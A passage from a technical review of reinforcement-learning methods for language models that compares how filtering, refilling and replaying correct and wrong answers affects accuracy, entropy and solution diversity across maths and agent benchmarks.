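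The difference was larger for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which can reason at length but did not do so in the format used for training. Training only on wrong answers raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it scores in its own reasoning mode, while training only on correct answers did not improve it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that imitating correct answers reinforced the model's current way of answering in that format and suppressed better ways it had already learned.

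Training only on wrong answers also has limits. Performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates, while the weighted version's performance held steady. Most of the evidence comes from Qwen models, which start out strong at maths. Penalizing a wrong answer can also only shift probability to answers that are already plausible under the model.

*EAPO* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) later tested the same split by training Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters on medical questions that have no single right answer. Answers received graded scores and counted as positive if they scored at least their group's average. Entropy again fell quickly with positive answers only and stayed high with negative answers only. The answers also grew shorter in the first case and longer in the second.

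The quality results depended on the measure and the test set. On one of two test sets, a language model acting as judge gave 0.783 to the model trained on positive answers, 0.649 to GRPO and 0.544 to the model trained on negative answers. Measures of similarity to a reference answer ranked them in the reverse order. On the other test set, GRPO narrowly won on the judge's score. Zeng and colleagues found that similarity to the reference answers was highest when negative answers had five times the weight of positive ones, which resembles the tenfold weighting in the maths experiments. On the judge's score, however, the positive answers had helped more.

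### Refilling the batch

Reinforce-Rej drops uninformative prompts and trains on whatever is left. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, also replace them. Their system, which they built to train the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, fills each batch as follows:

1. Sample 16 answers to each prompt in a new set.
2. Discard every prompt whose answers are all correct or all wrong.
3. If fewer than 512 prompts have survived so far, sample more prompts and repeat.
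4. Compute GRPO advantages for the surviving answers, correct and wrong, and update the model.

This zero-variance filter, called dynamic sampling, is much milder than RAFT because it keeps failures in groups that also contain successes. It also keeps GRPO's balance between hard and easy prompts. Refilling the batch prevents updates from becoming noisier as the number of prompts the model solves on every attempt grows.

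Without refilling, the batch can shrink by more than half. Yoo and colleagues counted the answers that survived such a filter during the first 200 steps of GRPO. With the smallest of three models, about 34% survived, and most of the discarded answers came from all-wrong groups. With the larger models, 44 to 49% survived, and more of the discarded answers came from all-correct groups.

Adding the filter raised the accuracy of Yu and colleagues' model on the AIME 2024 contest from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any of their five additions to GRPO. They added it last, so the experiment doesn't show how much it would help alone. The extra sampling did not slow training overall, because the model needed fewer updates and the longest answers already took up most of the generation time. Khatri and colleagues include the filter in a recipe that they scaled to 100,000 GPU-hours, and they also permanently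 remove any prompt that the model solves at least 90% of the time.

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found no lasting benefit from the filter. Accuracy peaked at around step 75. After that, the run with the filter improved less than the run without it, and each step took more compute. The paper's explanation is that the filter can remove a prompt's correct answers and leave only inferior ones to compare. That doesn't fit the rule above, which keeps or drops all the answers to a prompt together.

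A group with zero advantage can still change the model if the loss contains other terms. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 problems that a model had answered correctly in either all or none of 512 attempts. When the model trained on them with GRPO, the KL penalty for drifting from the original model dominated the updates. A filter can exempt such prompts from the penalty, but *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) found that on hard problems this reduced but did not eliminate sudden rises in entropy. Training was most stable with no KL or entropy term.

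### When the model finds no correct answer

Dropping or replacing a prompt whose answers were all wrong does not help the model solve it. If the model solves a prompt 1% of the time, eight answers will all be wrong 92% of the time, and 16 will all be wrong 85% of the time. When the chance *p* of solving a prompt is very small, the chance that a group of G answers contains a success is about G × *p*, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes, so even a tiny improvement in *p* makes the prompt noticeably more useful.

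*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises DAPO for giving every prompt the same number of attempts, which means it nearly always discards hard prompts and replaces them with prompts of middling difficulty. The paper's method gives harder prompts more attempts. Waiting to sample a correct answer by chance is also risky, because the model is changing in the meantime. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that training can settle on a common wrong answer before the model has sampled a rare correct one often enough to reinforce it. Pass@k then falls, and sampling at a higher temperature afterwards should not recover the correct answer.

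If the model never samples a correct answer, training stops. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied this problem in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, using a task in which a model must find a path through a graph. They tried methods that reward partial progress, encourage varied answers or assign credit to individual steps, but the model did not start learning with any of them. When they added easier versions of the task to the training set, without changing the algorithm, the model started learning and eventually solved the original version.

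An agent can also lose its successes after finding them. In *Zero Collapse*, Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) trained agents to bid in repeated auctions, where the best bid is only just high enough to win. An update that lowers the bids slightly too far makes the agent lose every auction and earn nothing. REINFORCE without a baseline gives these attempts a weight of zero, as a non-zero-return filter would, so the agent can recover only if it happens to win again. At one learning rate, all three runs improved briefly and then fell to almost zero reward. Subtracting a baseline gave losing bids a negative weight, which made learning steadier near the threshold for winning, but it didn't reliably push the bids back up once the agent had stopped winning. Limiting the size of each update worked better and let REINFORCE keep its high rewards in every run.

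All-wrong groups may still contain useful information. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) compared failures on prompts that a model later learned to solve with failures on prompts it never solved. The model was more uncertain near the start of its failed answers to the prompts it later learned to solve. A filter that treats all these failures alike can't use that difference.

Several methods give all-wrong groups some weight, and *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) compares its own method with four of them. RL-ZVP weights each token according to the model's entropy at that point, and LENS penalises wrong answers more heavily when the model was more confident in them. The other two train on solutions from a stronger model. The paper's own method puts the stronger model's help into the prompt instead, and it scored higher than all four on text, images and video.

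### Dropping failures only on extra attempts

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *EFRame*, apply a success-only filter just where failures are most numerous and keep them everywhere else. They trained Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images as well as text, on geometry problems:

1. The model gives five answers to each prompt. If some are correct and some wrong, it trains on all five, as in GRPO.
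2. If all five are wrong, the model makes 20 more attempts at a higher temperature, which produces more varied answers.
3. The system computes advantages within those 20 answers, then discards the wrong ones and trains on any that are correct.
4. It stores answers with an advantage above 1 or below −1 and replays some of them every five steps.

If a model solves a prompt 1% of the time, its first five attempts all fail 95% of the time, and the next 20 include at least one correct answer 18% of the time. A single success among those 20 has an advantage of +4.36, and each of the 19 failures has −0.23. Wang, Wei and colleagues argue that the many small penalties add noise and can obscure the one useful example. The filter removes over 95% of the answers from the extra attempts.

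RAFT mostly reinforces answers that the model already gives often, which lowers the policy's entropy. The extra attempts find answers that the model hardly ever gives, and making those answers more common raises entropy. Replay then lowers it again as the model learns the new answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues adjust the sampling temperature and buffer size to keep entropy at a moderate level, where accuracy was highest.

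| Training | Accuracy on Geometry3K | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.44% | – |
| GRPO | 50.75% | 327 seconds |
| DAPO | 49.09% | 182 seconds |
| EFRame | 55.24% | 442 seconds |

EFRame beat GRPO by 4.5 points. The paper's headline figure of 36.5% compares the two methods' gains over the untrained model. On four other benchmarks EFRame's lead was smaller, with an average score of 55.13% against 54.19% for GRPO and 54.45% for DAPO. EFRame also took 35% more time per step than GRPO, and the accuracy table does not compare the methods at equal training time.

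Wang, Wei and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time, which showed how much the filter depends on the rest. When they kept the failures from the extra attempts, the model improved quickly on its training problems but hardly at all on the test problems. Its training reward levelled off early without the extra attempts. Without replay, accuracy fell below that of ordinary GRPO, because each rare success raised entropy and the model had no further chance to learn from it.

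## Language-model agents that replay their own successes

A language-model agent alternates between writing text and acting, for instance by searching a website or running code. It may take dozens of steps before receiving feedback on whether it succeeded. Attempts are slow to collect and early successes are rare, so designers have a strong reason to train on each success more than once. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins*, by researchers at the Chinese company Tencent, adapts self-imitation learning to these agents in a method called SPEAR.

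### A few early successes can end exploration

The Tencent researchers first tried replay in its original form while training the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to solve maths problems with a code interpreter, which runs the programs the model writes. At the start the model used the tool badly, forgetting to import modules or print its results, so its first successes probably relied mostly on reasoning in text. Replay then trained the model repeatedly on those few successes. Entropy collapsed, and the model never shifted to solving problems with code.

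The researchers call this stagnation irreversible, based on training curves for one model. They report no attempt to restart exploration afterwards. Similarly, the gridworld agents stopped looking for the treasure once they had learned to collect the apples.

SPEAR counters the problem by delaying imitation. The replay loss has a weight γ that rises from 0 to 1 over the first T training steps:

γ = ½ · (1 − cos(πt/T))

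Replay has about 15% of its full weight a quarter of the way through this period and 50% halfway through. The researchers set the period's length, T, to 100 steps for household tasks, 200 for online shopping and 300 for maths, where it lasts for the whole run.

SPEAR also rewards the agent for using tools. Each valid tool call adds 0.1, up to a total of 1, and this bonus fades to zero over 200 steps. Without it, the maths agent received so many error messages that it stopped using code. With a permanent bonus, it kept calling the tool until it had no room left for its final answer, and accuracy fell. As a further safeguard, SPEAR leaves out of the replay loss a random selection of the tokens whose updates would lower entropy most.

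### Testing each attempt twice

SPEAR applies the positive-advantage filter once when it stores an attempt and again before it replays it:

1. The agent makes a batch of attempts, and GRPO trains on all of them, including the failures.
2. Attempts with a positive advantage enter a buffer that holds 2,048.
3. When the buffer is full, which takes two or three steps, SPEAR recalculates every stored advantage and discards the attempts that no longer have a positive one.
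4. The next update combines the fresh batch with the remaining stored attempts. SPEAR then empties the buffer and starts again.

The Atari agents could recalculate advantages with their value network. GRPO has none, and a new group average would require a new group of attempts, so SPEAR uses a cheaper standard:

new advantage = reward − median of recent group averages

The second test matters because a positive advantage doesn't always mean success. SPEAR gives +1 for success and −1 for failure, plus 0.1 for correct formatting and the tool bonus. Early in training, a failed attempt with eight tool calls earns −0.1, and one with two calls earns −0.7. If a whole group fails with an average reward of −0.4, the attempt with eight calls has a positive advantage and enters the buffer. If the median reward across all tasks is 0.2, that attempt's new advantage is −0.3 and SPEAR discards it.

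This step's main effect is probably to compare each attempt with the agent's results on all tasks instead of on one. The researchers present it as a correction for stale advantages, but the stored attempts are only a few training steps old. Comparing across all tasks also removes the extra weight that GRPO gives to successes on hard tasks. If the median is 0.2, a success that earns a reward of 1.1 has a replay weight of 0.9 whether the task is easy or hard.

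### What self-imitation added

The researchers tested SPEAR on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as heating an object and putting it away, and on WebShop, a simulated shopping site with 1.1 million products. The table shows success rates after they added self-imitation to GRPO, and after they also added the tool bonus.

| Model and task | GRPO | With self-imitation | With the tool bonus too |
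|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, ALFWorld | 72.8% | 77.3% | 88.9% |
| 1.5B, WebShop | 56.8% | 74.2% | 77.5% |
| 7B, ALFWorld | 77.6% | 90.6% | 85.2% |
| 7B, WebShop | 66.1% | 83.4% | 84.6% |

Self-imitation accounted for most of the gain on WebShop, but the smaller model's gain on ALFWorld came mainly from the tool bonus. The 7B model's score of 90.6% may be a copying error, because the paper gives exactly the same scores on all six types of household task for a 1.5B model trained with a different algorithm.

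SPEAR's gains shrink as the baseline improves. The researchers also built a stronger version of GRPO that, among other changes, drops the quarter of groups whose rewards vary least. Adding SPEAR to this version raised the 1.5B model's success rates by 8.6 points on ALFWorld and 13.9 on WebShop, but the 7B model's by only 1.4 and 4.3.

In maths, self-imitation improved accuracy on both test contests only when combined with the tool bonus. The researchers trained two 32-billion-parameter models, each with two limits on answer length. In all four cases, self-imitation alone lowered accuracy on AIME 2024, by 0.1 to 1.2 points, and raised it on AIME 2025, by 0.9 to 5.4 points. The full method, which includes the bonus, raised accuracy by 0.5 to 3.8 points on AIME 2024 and by 3.2 to 6.1 points on AIME 2025. The researchers suspect that replaying attempts with many tool calls made the agent's attempts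 grow longer too quickly, which destabilized training.

They varied the settings on WebShop with the 7B model. As the buffer grew, success rose and then fell. They attribute the drop to older attempts and less frequent imitation. Skipping the second test or starting imitation too early hurt performance. None of these experiments also replayed failures, so they don't show how much of the gain depends on the filter. The self-imitation runs also made more updates than plain GRPO.

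The researchers name unreliable tools as a limitation. If a search engine fails at random, one attempt may beat another by luck, as in the jackpot gamble. Both of SPEAR's tests compare a single reward with a typical one, so neither would detect such luck.

*ARPO* (2025) adds experience replay to GRPO for agents that operate a computer through its screen. On OSWorld, a set of everyday computer tasks, it raised the success rate of the model UI-TARS-1.5 from 23.5% to 29.9%, with at most 15 steps per attempt. The 23.5% was measured before this training, so the gain includes the effect of GRPO as well as replay.

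### Starting again with a store of correct answers

SPEAR's stored attempts come from slightly earlier versions of the agent. In *RLEP*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) instead used attempts from a model that had already finished training. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math for 400 steps, had it answer each question 64 times, and stored the answers that a checker confirmed as correct. They kept only questions with at least two correct answers. They then restarted training from the original model. For each question, they combined 16 new answers from the model with two stored answers picked at random, without trying to balance different solution modes.

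The method calculates advantages over all 18 answers, 16 new and two stored. If the new answers are all wrong, plain GRPO learns nothing from the question. With the two stored correct answers added, each stored success has an advantage of +2.83 and each new failure −0.35. Once the model answers correctly every time, all 18 advantages are zero and the stored answers have no further effect. If half the new answers are correct, the stored ones raise the group average, so each new success counts slightly less than it would without them and each failure slightly more.

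| Test | Without replay | With stored successes |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.2% | 39.9% |
| AIME 2025 | 19.8% | 22.3% |
| AMC 2023 | 77.0% | 82.2% |

On AIME 2024, the second run matched the first run's best score after 135 steps instead of 380. But this comparison excludes the 400 steps and the 64 answers per question that went into building the store. Each AIME score is also the highest point on its learning curve, which makes small differences less reliable.

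Unlike most replayed experience, the stored answers come from a better policy than the one being trained, at least early in training. The experiment therefore partly tests learning from a stronger model, and it provides little evidence about whether an agent can improve by repeating a weaker model's lucky successes.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the filter directly by replaying wrong answers along with the correct ones. They report no measurable improvement but give no scores for the comparison. They suggest that mistakes vary so much between models and stages of training that penalising old ones teaches the current model very little. In both versions, the model kept learning from its own new failures.

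### Replaying by size instead of sign

Yoo and colleagues, whose method ranks answers by the size of the advantage, let failures back in on the same terms as successes. Each training step works as follows:

1. The model gives eight answers to each of 256 questions.
2. A zero-variance filter drops every question whose answers are all correct or all wrong.
3. The system draws half as many answers again from the buffer and adds them to the surviving new ones.
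4. GRPO updates the model on the combined batch.
5. The new answers enter the buffer, and the system deletes any that are more than ten steps old.

The filter in step 2 also keeps answers with zero advantage out of the buffer, where they would take up space.

Step 3 draws each answer with a probability proportional to the square root of the size of its advantage. In a group with one correct answer and seven failures, the success has an advantage of +2.65 and each failure −0.38, so the system draws the success 2.65 times as often as any one failure. The success and the seven failures have equal total weight in the fresh batch, but in replay the success has about 2.65 times the combined weight of the failures. In a group with seven correct answers and one failure, replay instead gives more weight to the failure.

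The method can therefore behave much like a success filter when most questions are hard for the model. Before training, Yoo and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 5,000 questions. When exactly one of the 4-billion-parameter (4B) model's eight answers differed from the rest in correctness, it was the correct one 99% of the time. As the model learns, the odd answer is more often a failure. Over the first 200 steps of ordinary GRPO, the 4B model already got all eight answers right on 21% of questions.

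The table gives average accuracy on five sets of maths problems over three runs. The two versions of naive replay draw the whole batch from a pool of new and old answers and store the eight answers to each question as a group. One version picks groups at random, and the other favours groups with an even mix of right and wrong answers.

| Training | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no replay | 11.18% | 15.86% | 27.77% |
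| Naive replay, random | 11.30% | 15.77% | 26.94% |
| Naive replay, evenly mixed groups | 11.43% | 15.80% | 25.95% |
| Replay by size of advantage | 11.79% | 16.46% | 29.43% |

The new method gained 0.61, 0.60 and 1.66 points over GRPO, while naive replay lost 0.83 and 1.82 points at 4B. The largest gain, at 4B, is the least certain, because the standard deviation between runs was 2.25 points with replay and 0.98 without, compared with 0.18 and 0.10 at 1.7B. The share of problems that the 4B model solved at least once in 8 or 16 attempts rose more, from 42.0% to 48.9%. Training on extra answers made each step at 4B 24% slower, but the method still led by 0.75 points on the four contest sets after both models had used equal computation for updates.

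### Age, fresh data and priority

Yoo and colleagues changed one part at a time on the 1.7B model and ran each version once. In the next table, every row with replay keeps the whole fresh batch, and the age limit is ten steps unless stated otherwise. The last column gives the share of problems solved at least once.

| Replay at 1.7B | Accuracy | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.75% | 27.64% |
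| Whole groups at random | 15.94% | 27.48% |
| Single answers at random | 16.19% | 28.96% |
| Single answers by size of advantage | 16.58% | 32.35% |
| The same, up to 1 step old | 16.49% | 29.59% |
| The same, up to 30 steps old | 16.01% | 27.34% |
| The same, up to 60 steps old | 15.28% | 26.66% |

Raising the age limit from 10 to 60 steps lowered accuracy from 16.58% to 15.28%, below the run without replay. The model's probabilities for the old answers had not changed much. Even with answers up to 60 steps old, fewer than 1% of the importance ratios for replayed answers were far enough from 1 for clipping to stop the update.

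Outdated advantages may explain part of the harm. Suppose the model solved a question in one of eight attempts when the system stored the success, and now solves it in seven of eight. A new success would have an advantage of +0.38, but the stored one keeps its original advantage of +2.65 and its high priority. A short age limit on stored successes keeps this error small. SPEAR recalculates advantages to address it, but uses a single median, which would not reflect progress on one question.

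Keeping the fresh batch intact also matters. The 4B model reached 23.54% with a version that ranked answers by advantage but drew the whole batch from a pool of fresh and buffered answers, compared with 26.71% for GRPO in the same test. With a ten-step limit, the buffer holds about ten times as many answers as the fresh batch, so a random draw from the pool would be only about one-eleventh fresh.

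Training can replace the answers that the zero-variance filter drops by replaying earlier ones or, as DAPO does, by generating new ones until the batch is full. This refilling can require agents to generate many more answers. In *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026), which covers agents that answer questions with a search engine, DAPO generated 309,248 answers and GRPO 204,800, yet DAPO's average score was lower (0.404 against 0.417). In maths, Zhang and colleagues found that refilling improved accuracy, but that using larger batches for each update matched that accuracy without refilling. Each step took about 160 seconds with the larger batches and 220 with refilling, which became slower still as training went on. Yoo and colleagues did not compare their method with refilling.

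The experiments covered only maths tasks and runs of up to 200 steps. A single run with an 8-billion-parameter model, using half the usual batch size, showed almost no gain (29.97% against 29.84%). The researchers suspect that fewer questions were hard enough for the stronger model to produce rare successes. Before training, the odd answer out was a success in 86% of the relevant groups at 8B, compared with 99% at 4B. If that is the reason, the method's gains at smaller sizes came largely from replaying successes. But the researchers did not test replaying successes and failures separately, and one run can't settle the question.

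### How much the filter itself contributes

None of these studies reports a comparison of two replay systems that differ only in whether they can replay failures. In the closest test, Zhang and colleagues added wrong answers to their store and saw no measurable change. The 1.7B experiments also suggest that recent failures do little harm, since randomly replaying single answers of both signs gave slightly higher accuracy than no replay. In earlier experiments where stored failures made models collapse, such as those of Arnal and colleagues, the data were often much older.

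A tight age limit and a full fresh batch may therefore remove much of the need for a success filter, at least in maths. The filter can still save memory and computation, since a system that stores only successes has fewer answers to keep and train on. Unlike an age limit, the filter in SPEAR also lowers the entropy of agents that would otherwise remain uncertain about what to do, by adding weight to successes late in training.

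Stored failures may be most useful on questions that the model has mastered. *R3* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses replay to repair the groups that a zero-variance filter would drop. If every new answer to a question is wrong, it adds stored successes, and if every answer is correct, it adds stored failures. If one stored failure is added to eight correct answers, GRPO's formula gives the failure an advantage of −2.83 and each correct answer +0.35. Training then reinforces correct answers that would otherwise have had no effect, which could also narrow the model's range of solutions.

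Jiang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reached 47.5% on AIME 2024. Removing replay lowered the score to 35.6%, a larger drop than removing either of the method's other two parts caused. They did not test the two kinds of replay separately, so the benefit may have come mostly from giving the model successes on questions it was failing.

Failures may do more harm in agent tasks than in maths, even when they are fresh. Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, trained agents on ALFWorld and WebShop without a replay buffer and found that entropy repeatedly rose sharply and then fell. They attribute this to the similarity between successful and failed attempts. Two shopping attempts may differ only in the last click, so an update that makes the failed one less likely also makes the successful one less likely.

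They express this as a sum over the attempts in a group. Each attempt contributes its advantage multiplied by its overlap, which measures how much an update that makes the attempt more likely also raises the group's average log-probability. The sign of the sum shows whether that average rises or falls. Suppose two successes each have an advantage of +1 and an overlap of 0.4, and two failures each have an advantage of −1 and an overlap of 0.6. The sum is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, so the attempts become less likely on average, possibly including the successes. If the agent trained only on the successes, the sum would be +0.8.

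This is an argument for a success filter on fresh attempts, which Li and colleagues did not test. SPEAR's replayed successes could counteract the interference but not remove it, because SPEAR still trains on every failure in the fresh batch.

The same experiments show a risk in keeping every success. When entropy was high, agents repeated sentences and selected product options that did not appear on the page. Some of these attempts still earned the reward, so training reinforced these behaviors, which often persisted after entropy had fallen. A non-zero-return filter would store such attempts too.

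Li and colleagues reduced the interference without discarding anything. They trained the model so that a small classifier could use its internal representations to tell successful attempts from failed ones, which made updates on one kind affect the other less. With GRPO and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised the success rate on WebShop from 77.0% to 80.1%, and the agents repeated themselves less.

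## Measuring the loss of alternative solutions, and replay that preserves them

Many problems have several correct answers, or several good ways to reach the same one. A reward of 1 for any correct answer gives a model no reason to keep more than one of these solutions, and pass@k doesn't reveal the loss. Success-only training narrows a policy quickly, as the falling entropy in earlier experiments showed, but ordinary training on fresh answers can also settle on a single solution. Replay can speed up this narrowing or prevent it, depending on which successes the buffer holds and how often the model trains on each.

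### How the more common answer takes over

Suppose a model gives correct answer A with probability 0.6, correct answer B with probability 0.3 and a wrong answer with probability 0.1. The reward is 1 for A or B and 0 otherwise, so the average reward is 0.9 and both correct answers have an advantage of 0.1. If each answer has its own logit and the step size is 1, the expected update changes each logit by the answer's probability times its advantage:

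- A rises by 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06.
- B rises by 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03.
- The wrong answer falls by 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

A gains more than B only because the model samples it more often. The next update starts from a wider gap, so A pulls further ahead. With small steps, the ratio of A to B grows from 2:1 to about 4:1 by the time wrong answers have fallen to 1%, and to about 10:1 when they reach 0.1%. Progress slows because the advantage of a correct answer shrinks as wrong answers become rarer.

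Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive this for any number of answers and attribute it to the objective, which weights each answer's reward by its probability. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, point out that once every answer the model gives is correct, any split between A and B earns the same reward under that objective. They attribute the collapse to how training samples and reinforces answers.

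Adding a KL penalty for leaving the starting model changes the objective so that the best policy keeps equally rewarded answers in their original ratio. But Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, found that training may never reach that policy. They simulated a model with 300 possible answers and two correct modes. Even when the modes started equally likely, random differences between samples made their probabilities diverge, generally faster with smaller groups. In a larger set of 900 runs, all with a KL penalty, 92.4% reached a point where one mode would appear less than once per group on average. Only 2.6% of those runs recovered within the next 200 updates.

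### How the buffer changes the balance

Replay moves the policy towards the mix of answers drawn from the buffer. In the example, each answer's logit changes by that answer's share of the replayed examples minus its current probability.

| Update | A | B | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh answers | +0.06 | +0.03 | −0.09 |
| Replay of one copy each | −0.10 | +0.20 | −0.10 |
| Replay of two copies of A for each B | +0.07 | +0.03 | −0.10 |
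| Replay of A only | +0.40 | −0.30 | −0.10 |

Replaying one copy of each answer reduces A's lead over B. Replaying answers in proportion to how often the model discovered them has a target of two A's for every B, and it holds that ratio in the long run. If the counts include new answers, that target shifts towards A as A becomes more common. Replaying only A pushes B out.

Replaying successes therefore narrows a policy when the buffer is more skewed toward one solution than the policy is, and preserves alternatives when the buffer is more even than the policy. A positive-advantage or non-zero-return filter doesn't determine which happens, because A and B both pass it.

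In the example, equal replay stops A's lead from growing even at a tenth of the weight of the fresh update, where it makes both logits rise by 0.05. Replay matters most when an answer has become rare. If B's probability falls to 0.001, its expected fresh update is below 0.001, but its replay update is 0.499.

Sinha and colleagues rebalance newly sampled answers without a replay buffer. They divide each answer's reward by the share of the group that gave the same answer. With exact probabilities, the logits in the example would change by −0.2, +0.4 and −0.2, twice the changes from equal replay. But the method can reinforce B only when B appears in the current group.

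### A benchmark that identifies each solution

Measuring this loss requires a rule for when two correct answers count as the same solution. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, October 2026) introduced ModeBench, a set of five task families with automatic checkers. Each checker tests whether an answer is correct and identifies its solution mode.

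| Task family | What the model must produce | What defines a mode | Known modes per test problem, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Colours for the blank points of a graph, with no two linked points alike | The colours chosen | 6.3 |
| Countdown | An expression that combines given numbers to reach a target | The expression, ignoring the order of terms in a sum or product | 4.5 |
| Python | A one-line function that returns a divisor of each of four numbers | The divisors returned | 229 |
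| MathIR | A sequence of steps that solves a linear equation | The equations along the way | 5 |
| PantryPlan | A set of ingredients that meets nutritional limits | The ingredients chosen | 18.2 |

Their diversity measure is the chance that two correct answers to the same problem belong to different modes. If q is each mode's share of the correct answers, then

diversity = 1 − (sum of q² over the modes)

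A model that always gives the same correct answer scores 0, and one that splits its correct answers evenly between two modes scores 0.5. In the example, A and B have shares of 2/3 and 1/3, so diversity is 0.44. Making wrong answers rarer doesn't change this score if A and B keep the same ratio. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) similarly distinguishes learning, which moves probability from failures to successes, from collapse, which concentrates the successes on fewer valid modes, even if no mode disappears.

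Counting distinct correct answers can be misleading because the count also depends on accuracy. A model that is right 20% of the time, split evenly between two answers, gives an average of 1.14 distinct correct answers in eight attempts. A model that is always right but gives one of the two answers 95% of the time averages 1.34. Yet the probability that two correct answers differ, a measure of diversity, is 0.5 for the first model and only 0.095 for the second.

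### Training reduces diversity

In the main experiments, the researchers trained three models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and repeated each run with five random seeds. Each task family had 384 training problems and 128 test problems. The models gave only a final answer, so the experiments don't measure variety in longer reasoning.

The researchers compared the diversity of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's solutions before and after training with GRPO and two variants, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL. Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and MaxRL gives successes more weight when they are rare. Diversity fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of method and task family. Before training, the model solved 73 of the 128 Python problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, it did so for as few as 22.

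Leading commercial models also concentrated on few solutions, although the experiment can't show whether reinforcement learning caused this. On a harder set of graph problems, all 1,024 answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were correct, but two answers to the same problem gave the same colouring 95.1% of the time. If the answers had been spread evenly over the known colourings, two would have matched about 19% of the time. Even 512 attempts per problem produced fewer than two distinct colourings on average.

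### One stored success for each mode

The replay method from d'Aliberti and colleagues applies a non-zero-return filter and then removes duplicates:

1. The model gives 16 fresh answers to a problem and trains on them as usual.
2. If a correct answer belongs to a new mode for that problem, the system stores it. Later answers in the same mode don't change the buffer, which holds up to 16 modes per problem and never removes one.
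3. At each update, the system takes the next problem that has stored answers and trains the model to imitate all of them with equal weight.

The replay update has about a tenth of the weight of a lone success in a fresh group. The method is called Re:Max when combined with MaxRL and Re:Dr when combined with Dr. GRPO. The researchers also tried giving Dr. GRPO more updates or larger groups, and storing only the first successful mode for each problem. RLEP, which replays successes without balancing modes, normally uses stores built in advance. These held little more than one mode per problem, so the researchers also tested a version that collected successes during training. The table shows results for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, averaged across the five task families.

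| Training | pass@8 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 44.4% | 0.004 |
| Dr. GRPO, 50% more updates | 43.4% | 0.013 |
| Dr. GRPO, 24 answers per group | 43.5% | 0.008 |
| RLEP, successes collected during training | 58.3% | 0.133 |
| One stored success per problem | 70.7% | 0.218 |
| One stored success per mode (Re:Dr) | 79.6% | 0.372 |

In another comparison in the paper, Re:Dr had a pass@8 of 74.8%, still far above the runs without replay. Storing one success per problem achieved 58% of Re:Dr's gain in diversity, even though replaying only A pushed B out in the example. Here, Dr. GRPO alone had left almost no diversity to lose, and the first stored success may often have differed from the answer that later became dominant.

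The researchers tested equal weighting directly by keeping the same buffer and changing only how much each mode counted. Over eight attempts, equal weighting produced 0.32 more distinct solutions beyond the first per problem than weighting modes by how often they appeared in fresh answers. Pass@8 differed by one point, but the uncertainty range ran from −12 to +14 points, so the test couldn't rule out a substantial effect on accuracy. The gain in solutions came mainly from graph colouring, Countdown and PantryPlan.

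Methods that change only the update on fresh answers increased average diversity less than Re:Max did. Re:Max raised it by 0.320 over Dr. GRPO. GAPO, which gives more credit to modes that are rare in the current group, raised it by 0.225 and beat Re:Max on PantryPlan. SetPO, which rewards answers that add variety to their group, raised it by 0.066. The other methods, including MaxRL without replay and the method from Lochab and colleagues, gained 0.02 or less. The researchers didn't tune the competing methods for ModeBench, which may have put those methods at a disadvantage.

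### How far the gains extend

Replay's accuracy advantage is partly due to weak learning in the runs without it. On Python, only 1.5% of Dr. GRPO's groups contained both correct and wrong answers, so nearly all its updates had no effect. In a single comparison on MathIR using a 7-billion-parameter model, MaxRL solved none of the test problems by the end of training, while Re:Max reached a pass@8 of 74.4%. Replay can therefore rescue training that has stalled or collapsed, as well as preserve alternatives. At 3 billion parameters, adding replay to MaxRL raised average pass@8 by 15.4 points and diversity by 0.088.

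The measured gain also depends on which solutions the checker counts as distinct. On harder Python problems, Re:Dr found about 0.43 more distinct solutions than Dr. GRPO in eight attempts. Counting the two divisors in a pair, such as 3 and 6 for 18, as the same solution reduced the gain to 0.08. The gain stayed above 0.5 under a second prompt that gave the model less guidance.

Extra modes are useful when a problem changes. After the models had answered, the researchers removed one option from each problem, such as a colour or an ingredient, and measured the chance that at least one of four correct answers still worked. Adding replay to Dr. GRPO raised that chance by 19.7 points on graph colouring and 9.8 on PantryPlan, but by only 0.1 on MathIR.

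On standard maths tests, the checker tests only the final answer, so the buffer stores one success per problem and can't balance different derivations. Re:Dr still raised pass@32 on the AMC 2023 contest from 76.7% to 85.0%. MaxRL reached 85.0% without replay, and adding replay left the score unchanged.

### Staying close to the starting model

A KL penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point can also preserve diversity. The penalty worked better than replay in two task families, Python and PantryPlan, because the starting model already used a wide range of solutions for them. On PantryPlan, the model's diversity was 0.91 before training. Training with the strongest penalty gave a diversity of 0.93 and a pass@8 of 82.5%, compared with 0.56 and 79.7% for Re:Dr.

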